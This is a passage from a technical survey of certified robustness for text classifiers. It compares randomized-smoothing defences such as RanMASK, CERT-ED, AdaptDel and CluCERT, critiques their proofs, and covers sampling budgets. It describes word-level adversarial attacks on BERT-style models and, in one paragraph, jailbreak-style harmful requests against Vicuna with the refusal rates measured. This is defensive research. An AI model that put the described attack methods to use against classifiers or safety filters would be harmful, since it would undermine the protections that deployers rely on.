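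The radii of CERT-ED and RanMASK are nearly the same, but CERT-ED's also cover insertions and deletions. On long texts, this wider guarantee seems to come with almost no drawback, and CERT-ED's clean accuracy is slightly higher. On IMDB at a rate of 95%, RanMASK's accuracy fell to chance, while CERT-ED still classified 85.6% of reviews correctly, with a median radius of 3.

AG News is the exception, and the table's results at the 80% rate show only part of the difference. At a 90% rate, RanMASK had a median radius of 4 and a clean accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 3 and 91.7% for CERT-ED. RanMASK's median certificate covered about 18,000 times as many texts, even though it doesn't cover insertions and deletions.

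Huang and colleagues explain this by the information that masking preserves. A masked copy still shows how long the text was and where each visible word stood, which helps when only a few words remain. On long texts, however, hundreds of mask tokens may confuse the base classifier. The results within AG News partly fit this explanation. Among the shortest quarter of news items, the median certificate covered about 10^17.7 texts with masking and 10^12.6 with deletion, whereas among the longest quarter it was slightly larger with deletion. Clean accuracy supports the explanation less clearly, because masking was also about one percentage point more accurate on the longest items.

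The number of surviving words may matter too. RanMASK always keeps the same number of words for a given text, while deleting each word independently sometimes leaves none. At a deletion rate of 90%, about 6% of the copies of a 27-word news item are empty. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so those votes are wasted for all texts with a different label.

The best deletion rate depends strongly on the task. At 99% deletion, the median radius for spam rose to 25 words, with a clean accuracy of 84.2%. On AG News, accuracy fell to 25.1%, about what random guessing among four topics would give.

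### Results under attack

Huang and colleagues also attacked both methods at a rate of 90%. Besides the substitution attacks from the previous section, they used BAE-I, which inserts words proposed by BERT, and Clare, which can insert, replace and merge words. The table gives the accuracy under attack in per cent, again with RanMASK first and CERT-ED second:

| Dataset | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE-I | Clare |
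|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 45.1 / 54.4 | 48.5 / 56.1 | 79.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 67.9 |
| IMDB | 52.4 / 55.3 | 53.0 / 54.0 | 81.9 / 71.1 | 85.5 / 82.3 |
| Spam | 93.5 / 94.7 | 93.9 / 95.5 | 96.0 / 94.9 | 95.4 / 95.2 |
| LUN | 88.8 / 92.4 | 90.5 / 93.9 | 96.4 / 96.6 | 93.8 / 95.3 |
| SatNews | 74.5 / 83.3 | 80.7 / 83.5 | 91.2 / 91.7 | 91.2 / 93.2 |

CERT-ED did better than RanMASK against both substitution attacks on every dataset, and also against DeepWordBug. RanMASK did better in six of the ten tests with BAE-I and Clare, even though its certificate doesn't cover insertions.

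The ten-minute time limit probably explains much of this. CERT-ED answers queries faster because its copies are shorter, so an attacker gets more attempts in the same time. On AG News, Clare made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. On SatNews, Clare ran out of time on every text for both methods, so those two figures are the clean accuracies.

A later test in *AdaptDel* supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues allowed every attack 3,000 queries and up to two hours per text. On 200 IMDB reviews, CERT-ED's accuracy was 67.5% under Clare and 69.0% under BAE-I, while RanMASK's was 68.0% under both. A model with no certificate, trained to resist small changes to its word vectors, kept about 73% accuracy under these two attacks but only 6% under BERT-Attack.

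### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

A single deletion rate suits texts of only one length. At 90%, a 30-word review keeps about three words, which may be too few to judge it, while a 900-word review keeps 90, probably more than necessary. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts. For a text of n words, its deletion rate is

max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where p_min is the lowest rate allowed and k is the number of words that a text of average length would keep at that rate. For IMDB with p_min = 0.9, k is 23. Reviews longer than average keep about 23 words each, however long they are, so the rate is 95% for 460 words and 97.5% for 920. Shorter reviews keep a tenth of their words.

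The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes a word also changes the deletion rate. The same dependence of the noise on the input undermined the certificates of WordDP and Text-RS, but AdaptDel accounts for it explicitly. If a copy contains only words shared by the original and attacked texts, the ratio of its probabilities under the two texts depends only on how many words it keeps. One can therefore group these copies by length and sort the groups by ratio.

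This is a *bounded knapsack problem*, a version of the earlier knapsack problem with a limited number of each type of item. Each item is a way of keeping i of the N shared words, and there are C(N, i) such items for each i. If the attacker lengthens the text, the deletion rate rises and copies with many words become relatively rarer, so the worst base classifier gives the winning label mainly to those copies. If the attacker shortens the text, the worst base classifier gives the winning label mainly to copies with few words.

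The change in deletion rate from a single edit usually makes little difference. One insertion into a 460-word review, for example, raises the rate from 0.9500 to about 0.9501. Replacements don't change the rate, so the earlier formula applies at the text's own rate. For vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the formula allows 11 replacements at a rate of 95%, compared with five at 90%.

The bound depends only on the lengths of the two texts and of their common subsequence. To certify a radius, a program can therefore check every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to it, rather than every possible text. For three edits there are ten combinations. The program increases the radius until a combination fails. The published algorithm returns the radius that failed instead of the last one that passed, so an implementation must subtract one. The reported radii look correct,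 though. With p_min = 0.5, the formula cannot certify a single replacement in a text of average length or less, which is consistent with the mean radius of only 0.34 on IMDB.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into bins by length. For each bin, it searches on training texts for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius while certified accuracy stays above a chosen level. One possible weakness is that the deletion rate can jump between bins, so a text just below a boundary may get a small radius.

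Huang and colleagues report that their methods raise the mean certified radius by over 50% on average. The details are less uniform. The table gives the mean radius, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, p_min 90% | AdaptDel, p_min 95% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 1.41 (48.4%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 4.26 (85.3%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
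| Spam | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 11.58 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 9.64 (96.2%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

Adapting the deletion rate to the length of the text, with p_min at 90%, increased the mean radius by between 14% and 32%, a worthwhile gain for almost no loss of accuracy. The average increase of over 50% depends on AdaptDel+, which more than doubled the radius on spam and LUN but hardly changed it on Yelp's one- to five-star reviews.

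Most of that doubling seems to come from heavier deletion rather than from the search. Raising p_min to 95% gives nearly the same radius on spam and LUN, with slightly better clean accuracy. The paper also reports certificates that cover up to 10^30 times as many texts, but that comparison uses CERT-ED at 90%. At 95%, the median CERT-ED certificate covered about 10^67 spam emails and 10^61 LUN articles, against 10^73 and 10^67 for AdaptDel+. That leaves a factor of about a million, which is small for numbers of this size.

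AdaptDel's larger radii are a reason to choose it over CERT-ED when the goal is a certificate, but its accuracy against existing attack programs was about the same.

### Text-CRS: shuffled words and noisy vectors

Text-CRS treats all four word operations as changes to a table of word vectors. The table has a fixed number of rows, n, and padding fills the unused ones. A replacement changes a row and a reordering permutes the rows. An insertion replaces rows at the end of the table with the new words, then moves them to where they belong in the text. A deletion turns rows into padding and moves them to the end.

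The section on synonyms has covered the certificate for replacements. For the other three, Zhang and colleagues use the following noise:

- For reordering, the program divides the rows into random groups and shuffles each group. The size of an attack is the sum of the distances that all the words move. The radius is λ(p_A − p_B), where λ grows with the group size and is at most n.
- For insertion, it shuffles the whole table and adds Gaussian noise to the vectors. The attack must stay within the reordering radius, and the vectors must change by less than the Gaussian radius for images.
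- For deletion, it shuffles the whole table and turns each row into padding with a fixed probability. The number of deleted words has its own radius, and the reordering radius applies as well.

With BERT, the certified accuracies in per cent were as follows. Where two figures appear, they are for the lowest and highest noise levels:

| Dataset | Unprotected, clean | Reordering, whole text shuffled | Insertion | Deletion |
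|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7 | 94.4 | 93.6 / 91.2 | 94.6 / 92.8 |
| Amazon | 94.4 | 93.8 | 94.4 / 89.0 | 93.8 / 88.6 |
| IMDB | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 / 84.0 | 91.4 / 89.2 |

As with synonyms, these figures come without a radius, so they count even texts with a very small certified radius. On texts that attacks had altered to fool an unprotected model, certified accuracy averaged 86.9% for reordering, 79.3% and 77.1% for two insertion attacks, and 77.1% for deletion. Those certificates are centered on the altered text, so they don't show that a certificate for the original would have covered the attack.

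In an appendix to *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues argue that the insertion and deletion certificates do not work as edit-distance certificates. Suppose a 50-word text fills the table and the attacker deletes the first word. The empty row moves 49 places to the end and the other 49 words each move up one place, for a total of 98 places. The reordering radius is at most 50, even for a unanimous vote. The total also exceeds the largest possible radius for any other text of more than two words that fills the table, so the guaranteed edit distance is 0.

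Insertions have a second problem, because the new word can be any word in the vocabulary and the largest distance between two word vectors exceeds every vector radius that Zhang and colleagues report. The certificate therefore does not cover an arbitrary inserted word, however long the text is.

The certificates still cover some attacks. With a reordering radius of 45, they cover the deletion of any one of the last 23 words in the 50-word text, provided the deletion radius also allows it, because a deletion near the end moves few other words. The objection is also weaker for texts with a lot of padding. If the table has 256 rows, the reordering radius can be as large as 256, which is enough to cover a total movement of 98.

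The reordering limit is unnecessary when the program shuffles the whole table. A complete shuffle produces the same distribution of copies whatever order the words were in, so reordering the text cannot change the vote shares. The accuracies listed in the table for complete shuffling therefore hold against every reordering. They are close to the unprotected model's, which suggests that word order matters little for these three tasks. It would matter more in a task where "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" need different labels.

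Shuffling within smaller groups is less safe than the formula suggests. Suppose a text of 200 different words is shuffled within four random groups of 50. If an attacker first swaps two neighbouring words, about 38% of the shuffled copies have an order that no copy of the original can have. In the worst case, that is more than enough to overturn a lead of ten percentage points. Yet even with λ at only half the group size, the formula gives a radius of 2.5 for that lead, so it certifies the prediction against this swap, which has a size of 2.

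Removing the reordering limit also improves the deletion certificate, because the overlap argument from *RS-Del* then applies directly and gives larger radii than Text-CRS's own formula. For a 50-word text, a deletion probability of 0.5 and a vote of 99% to 1%, the Text-CRS formula gives a radius of 1, while the overlap argument allows five deletions. The insertion certificate remains weak because its limit on the vectors still applies, so it covers only new words whose vectors are close to those of the rows they replace.

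Random deletion is the better choice when insertions are a threat. If word order is unimportant, a defender could also shuffle the remaining words. The randomized copies of the original and edited texts would still match whenever all the edited words are deleted, so the certificate would cover the same number of edits plus any reordering of the text. The base classifier would then have to classify a long article from a few dozen words in random order.

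## Preparing the base classifier for damaged text

Most classifiers learn from complete sentences. Such a classifier has never seen text like a 40-word news item with 36 words masked, so its votes may be little better than guesses. The certificate remains valid, but its radius shrinks. At this masking rate, a vote share of 0.95 certifies the prediction against five replaced words, 0.80 against three, and 0.65 against only one.

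Even light masking can lower accuracy. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) masked 5% of the words in the input to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model that they had not trained on masked text. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 84% on SST2 and from 85% to 82% on AG News.

The usual remedy is to train the classifier on damaged copies. A defender who can't retrain the model, perhaps because a company offers it only as an online service, can repair the copies before classifying them.

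### Training on the same kind of damage

SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED train the base classifier in basically the same way. Each training step alters a small batch of texts with the smoothing distribution that the certificate will use, then adjusts the network to predict the original labels. Each step draws new alterations, so the network trains on many different copies of each text.

When they use BERT, Ye and colleagues adjust only the top layer. Zeng and colleagues train for at most 20 passes through the data. Huang and colleagues allow up to 200 passes, but stop once the validation loss has not improved for 25. They use the same settings for every dataset, with or without smoothing.

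The main drawback is that a network trained for one masking rate may do badly at another. Zeng and colleagues report ten masking rates for AG News, and their recipe trains a separate classifier for each, which multiplies the training time.

Some training examples are also misleading. A copy of a positive review keeps the label "positive" even if the mask covers every positive word. The same few visible words can therefore appear with both labels, and the network can then do no better than predict the more common one.

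### A familiar mask token

BERT and RoBERTa are easier to adapt to masked text because they were pretrained with the mask token. But BERT's pretraining hid only about 15% of the tokens, so the model needs further training to handle text with 90% of its words masked.

Alpaca was trained to predict the next word, not to fill in masked words, so a mask token is an unfamiliar string in its prompt. Removing the token may work better than leaving it in.

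### When the decisive words disappear

Training can't recover information that is missing from a masked copy of the text. If "love" is the only emotional word in a text, as in Zeng and colleagues' example, a masking rate of 90% hides it in nine out of ten copies, leaving them neutral.

The example extends to texts with several decisive words. Suppose *m* words each reveal the label on their own and the other words reveal nothing. If the program masks each word with probability ρ, a copy keeps at least one decisive word with probability 1 − ρ^m. A perfect base classifier labels those copies correctly and must give the rest a default label. If the true label is not the default, its vote share is therefore 1 − ρ^m.

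The table shows how many decisive words such a text needs for a correct majority vote and for a certificate against one or three replaced words.

| Masking rate | Correct majority | One edit certified | Three edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 5 | impossible |
| 80% | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 95% | 14 | 16 | 21 |

These numbers are only a guide, because real classifiers also use weaker clues, but they make RanMASK's failure on SST2 unsurprising. At a masking rate of 90%, a typical 19-word sentence keeps two words, and few sentences contain seven words that each reveal the sentiment. RanMASK's accuracy was 49.6%, about what a classifier would get by giving every sentence the same label.

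Longer sentences don't necessarily improve accuracy under attack. On SST2, RanMASK's accuracy under TextFooler stayed between about 12% and 15% at every sentence length, although the masking rate was only 30%. On AG News, accuracy rose with length. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to longer news items containing more topic words, while the number of sentiment words hardly changes with length.

RanMASK's fall to 50% on IMDB at a masking rate of 95% probably has a different cause, since CERT-ED performed well with the same share of words deleted. The dozen or so words left in either case must therefore usually have contained enough information. Besides the confusing effect of so many mask tokens, the training may have contributed. Huang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each model, so a different learning rate, or a masking rate that rises gradually during training, might have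 prevented the collapse.

The radius alone does not reveal such a collapse. Huang and colleagues list a median radius of 2 for the failed IMDB classifier. A classifier that labels every review positive never changes its prediction, so on a balanced dataset it gets 50% certified accuracy at the largest radius that the masking rate allows. Before certification, a defender should check how often the network predicts each label on masked validation texts.

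### Letting a language model repair its own input

Repairing noisy inputs before classification began with images, where a separate network removes the added noise. Zhang and colleagues use one language model, Alpaca, to both repair and classify text, and call the method self-denoising. They give Alpaca a masked copy of the text and instruct it to replace each mask with one suitable word. For SST2, they also include some worked examples. Alpaca then classifies the completed text. Neither step requires training.

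If most words are missing, the completed sentence may mean something quite different from the original. At masking rates of 70% or more, the program therefore removes the masks and classifies the remaining words as they are.

*Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) presents the same certification results and adds tests on harmful requests. Both papers compare self-denoising with RanMASK on an Alpaca model not trained on masked text. They report that self-denoising improves certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST2 and 26.3% on AG News when an attacker can change 5% of the words. These must be relative gains, because accuracies measured on 100 test texts can only differ by whole percentage points. With so few texts, each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

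The gains seem to have little to do with filling in words. For each percentage of changed words, the researchers chose the best masking rate on validation data:

| Changed words | SST2: RanMASK | SST2: self-denoising | AG News: RanMASK | AG News: self-denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 3% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 4% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 5% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
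| 10% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At masking rates of 50% or less, even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction against one replaced word. The validation step could still choose such rates because 4% of a 19-word sentence is less than one word. For most texts, the figures for the smallest percentages therefore measure ordinary accuracy rather than protection against an edit.

From 5% upwards, every chosen rate is at least 70%, and at those rates the program removes the masks. The reported gains of 11.5% and 26.3% therefore come from removing masks. A defender who removes the masks could instead delete each word independently and use CERT-ED's certificate, which also covers insertions and deletions.

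Filling in the masked words did help in tests against attack programs, where the masking rate was only 5%. On AG News, Alpaca's accuracy under DeepWordBug was 58.5% without a defence, 58.0% with RanMASK and 70.0% with self-denoising. On SST2, the figures were 52.0%, 52.5% and 64.5%, respectively.

Ji and colleagues also tested Vicuna, another language model, on 50 harmful requests with added text that had tricked the unprotected model into answering. With 30% of the words masked, Vicuna recognised and refused 86% of the requests without repair and 100% with it. Repair made almost no difference against an attacker who kept rewriting the request based on the protected model's answers, with refusal rates of 66% and 68%. These masking rates are too low for a majority vote to certify anything.

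### Repair with a separate model

*MaskPure* uses one BERT model to fill in masked words and another to classify the result. The first learns to fill masks in texts from the same dataset, while the classifier trains only on ordinary text. In the attack tests, *MaskPure* makes 11 copies of the input, masks 30% of the words in each, fills them in, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions.

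On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 84.0%, compared with 16.5% for an unprotected BERT. Much of this improvement comes from hiding information from the attack program. Accuracy is 84.0% when the program receives only the winning label, 69.3% when it also receives the vote shares, and 53.5% with averaged scores.

*MaskPure* reports a modest median certified radius of 2 words on AG News at masking rates of 60% and 70%, the same as RanMASK, although neither rate can certify more than one word for a text of average length. Its clean accuracy was 94.0% and 93.1% at these rates, compared with 95.7% and 94.5% for RanMASK. RanMASK used the stronger RoBERTa model, so repair probably comes close to noise-matched training at these rates. *MaskPure* gives no results above 70%, where larger radii become possible but each masked copy has fewer words to guide the repair.

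The method imitates diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes mask-and-fill repair as a single-step version of this process. It also covers DiffuseDef, which adds noise to the network's internal representation of the text, removes it over several steps and averages the results. DiffuseDef reportedly improves accuracy under attack, but a word-level certificate would also need a limit on how much editing one word can change the internal representation.

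### When repair keeps the certificate

The proof for masking relies on masked copies that the original and attacked texts have in common. If the repair step receives only such a copy, neither it nor the classifier that follows can treat the two texts differently.

In the notation of the general proof, h(z) is the probability that copy z receives the winning label. With a repair step D and a classifier f, it becomes

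h(z) = P[f(D(z)) = c].

This is still a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on z, which is all the proof requires. The repair step becomes part of the base classifier. The filling can be random as long as its probabilities depend only on the masked copy, so *MaskPure*'s assumption that the same masked copy always gets the same filling is unnecessary.

A repair step that also reads the unmasked input can invalidate the proof. It could restore every masked word, making all copies identical to the input and the vote unanimous. The RanMASK formula would then certify robustness to six replaced words in a 40-word text at a masking rate of 90%, even though the classifier would have no protection.

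A simple test is whether the repair program could run on a computer that has received only the damaged copy. Self-denoising and MaskPure pass.

*Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) uses a large language model to clean up the attacked text, without random masking. This may remove many attacks, but it gives no certificate. Adding random masking after the clean-up doesn't solve the problem. The certificate would cover a limited number of changes to the rewritten text, but the attacker edits the original, and one edited word there could lead the language model to rewrite the whole text differently.

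### Checking CluCERT

*CluCERT*, from December 2025, fails this test because its synonym fillings, text shortening and filtering of copies all depend on the unaltered input.

A language model shortens the text by ranking its words, and the certified radius counts changes to the shortened version. Replacing one word in the full text may alter the ranking and change several words in the shortened version. A radius of 3 may therefore not cover even one edit the attacker makes to the full text.

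The filter counts only the largest group of copies and also drops copies whose meaning is too far from the input. An attack changes the input, so it can change which copies the filter keeps, even among copies that the original and attacked texts could both have produced.

The vote count would be wrong even if the filter looked at each copy separately. Suppose the filter keeps 600 of 1,000 copies, and 540 of those vote "positive" and 60 "negative", a lead of 0.80 among the kept copies. If 30% of all copies show an edited word, the required lead is 0.60, so the prediction appears safe. But an attack could turn 300 of the positive votes negative, leaving 240 positive votes against 360 negative. Counting the dropped copies as abstentions gives the correct lead of 0.48, which is too small for a certificate.

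*CluCERT* also sets its factor γ to roughly the vote share, the same unsafe shortcut as in RanMASK. Its radii are therefore not certificates for the attacker's edits. The paper reports these averages with GPT-3.5 on 2,000 texts per dataset and 1,000 copies per text:

| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
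| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

GSM8K is a collection of math word problems, and *CluCERT* describes itself as the first work to apply such certificates to them. All four methods used the shortened texts, so even the RanMASK and self-denoising figures don't count edits to the original. Clustering adds a small gain of 0.07 to 0.13 words.

CluCERT may still be useful as a defence without a guarantee. In tests on AG News with Vicuna, TextBugger, which alters both characters and words, succeeded in 29.8% of attacks against CluCERT, compared with 34.4% against self-denoising and 47.1% against RanMASK. Taking synonyms from a word list instead of a language model also made CluCERT about 6.8 times faster than self-denoising.

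### Masking that depends on the words

The random step needs a similar check. RanMASK can use a language model to mask unlikely words more often. This option fails the check, but Zeng and colleagues use it only in attack tests, which need no proof.

An attacker could exploit such masking. For example, suppose the program shows one word of a three-word text and masks the other two. For the original text, it shows each word with probability one third, and the classifier labels all three copies "positive". Under the usual formula, one edit can change at most a third of the votes, so the label is certified. But if the attacker replaces the first word with one that the language model considers very likely, the program may show this word in 60% of the copies. If the classifier labels those copies "negative", the majority label changes.

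*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) also chooses the masked words by examining the input. Its method, RSMI, masks words to which the prediction is especially sensitive and adds Gaussian noise inside the network. With BERT on IMDB, RSMI kept an average accuracy of 65.1% under three attacks, compared with 31.0% for SAFER and 11.3% without a defence. The paper's theorem covers small changes to the word vectors under the Gaussian noise. It gives no bound on the number of replaced words and doesn't cover the choice of masks.

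### Choosing the rate on validation data

The best masking rate depends on how many edits the certificate should cover. In the earlier table, certifying one edit requires the fewest decisive words at a masking rate of 70%, while certifying three requires the fewest at 90%. The best rate for a real dataset also depends on how many useful words its texts contain, so the defender has to find it by experiment.

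A sensible procedure is to prepare a classifier for each candidate rate, certify a few hundred validation texts, and choose the rate with the highest certified accuracy at the required radius. The defender then measures the final result at that rate on separate test texts, because choosing the rate on the test texts would make the result look better than it is. The same procedure applies to choosing SAFER's limit on the size of its perturbation sets.

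Zeng and colleagues looked for the masking rate that gave the largest median radius with acceptable clean accuracy. On AG News, rates of 90% and 95% gave the same median radius, so they chose 90% for its higher clean accuracy. They left a faster search method to future work.

Accuracy under attack is a poor basis for choosing the masking rate. In the RanMASK experiments, Zhang and colleagues used it to choose the rate for their attack tests and settled on 5%, which is useless for a certificate.

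Their certified accuracies combine results from several smoothed classifiers, because each percentage of changed words has its own masking rate. A deployed system with one fixed rate would probably do worse at some of those percentages.

Zhang and colleagues also mention trying several masking rates for an individual text. Reporting the largest radius would be unsafe, because the proof compares the original and attacked texts at the same rate, and the program might choose a different rate for the attacked one. AdaptDel can vary its deletion rate only because its proof accounts for the change. Trying nine rates also gives nine chances of an unusually favourable sample, so the defender would have to divide the allowed probability of error among the nine rates.

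## Choosing the number of samples and what they cost

Every certificate so far relies on a vote share that one can only estimate from a random sample of copies. Cohen and colleagues call this the one major drawback of smoothing. The sample size limits the radius one can prove and accounts for nearly all of the computation.

### Two batches for one certificate

The standard procedure has four steps:

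1. Draw a first batch of copies, classify them, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw a second batch, independent of the first, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's vote share from the second batch alone.
4. Convert the bound into a radius, or abstain if the bound is too low.

When the two batches disagree in the CERT-ED experiments, Huang and colleagues report the first batch's label with a radius of 0 instead of abstaining. That label still counts towards clean accuracy, but it is not guaranteed to be the smoothed classifier's label. The published procedure for RanMASK compares the candidate with the correct answer and continues only if they match. This works on a test set, but the correct answer is unavailable in deployment, so a deployed system has to use the candidate.

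Picking the label and bounding its vote share on the same batch saves copies, but it is an error. The bound assumes that the label was fixed before counting, whereas the label that wins a batch has probably received more votes than its true share predicts. Suppose ten labels each have a vote share of 10%, and a batch contains 100 copies. For a label chosen in advance, the 95% lower bound exceeds 10% only if the label gets at least 16 votes, which happens 4% of the time. But in more than a third of batches, at least one of the ten labels gets 16 votes or more, so the winning label's bound is too high.

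Reusing the batch does less harm when a certificate requires more than half of the votes, since at most one label can have a true share above one half. The worst case is an exact tie between two labels, where the chance of a wrong claim rises from 5% to as much as 10%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure that uses a single batch in this way. With two labels, halving the allowed error would correct the procedure.

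Bounding the runner-up's probability does not require a separate batch of samples. For AdaptDel, Huang and colleagues assign half of the allowed error to the winner's lower bound and half to the largest upper bound among the other labels. The true runner-up's upper bound is rarely too low, and the largest upper bound is at least as high. Dividing the error by the number of labels, as Bojchevski and colleagues do, is therefore unnecessary for this comparison.

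### From a count to a lower bound

Suppose k of n copies vote for the candidate. If its true share is p, the number of votes follows a binomial distribution. The *Clopper-Pearson* lower bound is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α, the allowed error:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from k to n.

The lower bound exceeds the true share only if the count k is among the highest possible counts, which together have a probability of at most α. In practice, a program computes the bound with a standard function for the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, where n is the number of samples. Zeng and colleagues use this form.

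For a unanimous vote, the equation reduces to pⁿ = α, so the bound is α^(1/n). With an allowed error of α = 0.05, the bound is 0.9705 for n = 100 copies and 0.9994 for n = 5,000.

SAFER uses a simpler tool, *Hoeffding's inequality*. The probability that an observed share exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Ye and colleagues divide the allowed error δ equally among the |Y| labels and solve exp(−2nt²) = δ/|Y| for t. The certificate depends on the winner's lead, and in the worst case the winner's share is t too high and the runner-up's t too low. The lead therefore shrinks by

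2t = 2 · √( (ln(1/δ) + ln|Y|) / (2n) ).

For 5,000 copies, an error of 0.01 and two labels, this is 0.046.

This deduction can change whether a review is certified. In the earlier example of a review with ten replaceable words, a vote of 70% to 30% gave a lead of 0.40, and the certificate needed more than 0.366. The deduction lowers the lead to 0.354, so SAFER would not certify the review. Clopper-Pearson, applied to 5,000 fresh copies at the same error, gives a lead of about 0.369, which is just enough to certify it.

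The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality assumes every vote is as variable as an even split. It is loosest when the vote is clear. For 5,000 unanimous copies and an error of 0.05, it gives a lower bound of 0.983, while Clopper-Pearson gives 0.9994. There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for counting votes, but it is useful when a system averages probabilities, because Clopper-Pearson applies only to yes-or-no outcomes.

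### When more copies enlarge the radius

With two labels and a deletion rate of 0.95, 100 unanimous copies certify 12 words and 5,000 certify 13, the maximum at that rate. At a rate of 0.90, 100 unanimous copies are enough to certify the maximum of six.

The table gives the lower bounds and radii for other votes, using the Clopper-Pearson bound with an error of 0.05 and the CERT-ED formula for two labels:

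| Observed vote share | Copies | Lower bound | Radius at 95% deletion | Radius at 99% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0.970 | 12 | 63 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.997 | 13 | 68 |
| 100% | 4,000 | 0.999 | 13 | 68 |
| 95% | 100 | 0.898 | 9 | 50 |
| 95% | 1,000 | 0.937 | 11 | 57 |
| 95% | 4,000 | 0.944 | 11 | 58 |
| 60% | 100 | 0.513 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 0.574 | 1 | 7 |
| 60% | 4,000 | 0.587 | 1 | 9 |

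Going from 100 copies to 1,000 is usually worthwhile. Beyond that, the radius at 95% deletion stays the same in all three cases.

More copies help when the vote share p is just above the value needed to certify one more edit. The number required is roughly 2.7 · p(1 − p) divided by the square of the gap between p and that value, so halving the gap quadruples the number of copies. With 95% deletion, certifying two edits requires a share above 0.5975, so a text with an observed share of 0.60 would need about 104,000 copies. No number of copies would certify three edits for this text, because that requires a share above 0.643.

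When most of the text is deleted or masked, each edit can change the vote share only slightly, so a small difference in the bound on that share has a larger effect on the certified radius. At the 99.9% deletion rate from the malware experiments, 100 unanimous copies certify 635 bytes and 5,000 certify 691, one short of the maximum. Certificates close to the maximum also require a minimum number of copies. For a 40-word text with four visible words, a radius of six requires a vote share above 0.9925, which takes at least 401 unanimous votes to prove.

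### What the confidence level covers

A 95% confidence level applies to the random draw of copies for one text. If one repeated the procedure many times on that text, at most 5% of the runs would give a radius larger than the true vote share supports. The 5% is not the share of attacks that succeed, since even an unsupported radius may hold.

Over a test set of 1,000 texts, the worst case is an average of 50 unsupported certificates. The real number is probably much lower, because an error of nearly 5% requires a true share just below one of the thresholds. Someone who wants all the certificates to hold at once can divide the allowed error by the number of texts. This lowers the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the error only through its logarithm. For the 25,000 test reviews in IMDB, the allowed error per text becomes 0.000002, but 4,000 unanimous copies still give a bound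 of 0.9967, and the radius at 95% deletion remains 13.

A reported certified accuracy also depends on which texts the researchers tested, and sampling more perturbed copies of each text doesn't reduce this source of error. Ye and colleagues tested 1,250 randomly chosen IMDB reviews, so their 87.35% has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points from the choice of reviews alone. With a fixed amount of compute, testing more reviews with fewer copies each may give a more reliable figure.

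Repeated queries weaken the guarantee. If each run has a 5% error rate, a user who runs the procedure 20 times on one text and keeps the largest radius could have up to a 64% chance of an unsupported result. A service that expects a million certification requests can keep the total chance of error to at most 5% by setting the error per request at 0.05 divided by a million. With 5,000 copies that all receive the same label, this lowers the bound only from 0.9994 to 0.9966.

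### Predictions need samples too

The certificate applies to an ideal vote over all possible copies, but a deployed system can only take a sample. At the edge of the certified radius, the correct label might get just 51% of the ideal vote. It would then fail to win a majority 46% of the time in a vote over 100 copies, and 27% of the time in a vote over 1,000. An attacker who can submit the same text repeatedly would soon get a different answer, even though the certificate is correct.

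One remedy is to abstain unless the lower bound for the leading label is above one half. The attacker can then force abstentions but will rarely cause a wrong label. The other is to reserve part of the margin when certifying. By Hoeffding's inequality, a vote over 1,000 copies gives the right majority at least 99.9% of the time if the ideal share is at least 0.559. Requiring this share after the attack, instead of 0.5, lowers the largest radius at 95% deletion from 13 words to 11, but the smaller radius covers the answers users actually receive.

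Predicting takes much less computation than certifying. A vote over 100 copies is enough for most clear cases, and Zeng et al. and Huang et al. both used that number when they attacked their classifiers. A service needs a prediction for every text, but it can limit certificates to a test set or individual disputed decisions. Even so, predicting with 100 copies requires 100 runs of the base classifier, while an unprotected system needs one.

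### Budgets and running times

The main methods use similar numbers of copies:

| Method | To pick the label | To bound its share | Allowed error | Texts tested per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | no separate batch | 5,000 | 0.01 | 1,250 or 6,500 |
| RanMASK | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| CERT-ED | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 | 2,378 to 25,000 |
| AdaptDel | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 | 2,378 to 25,000 |

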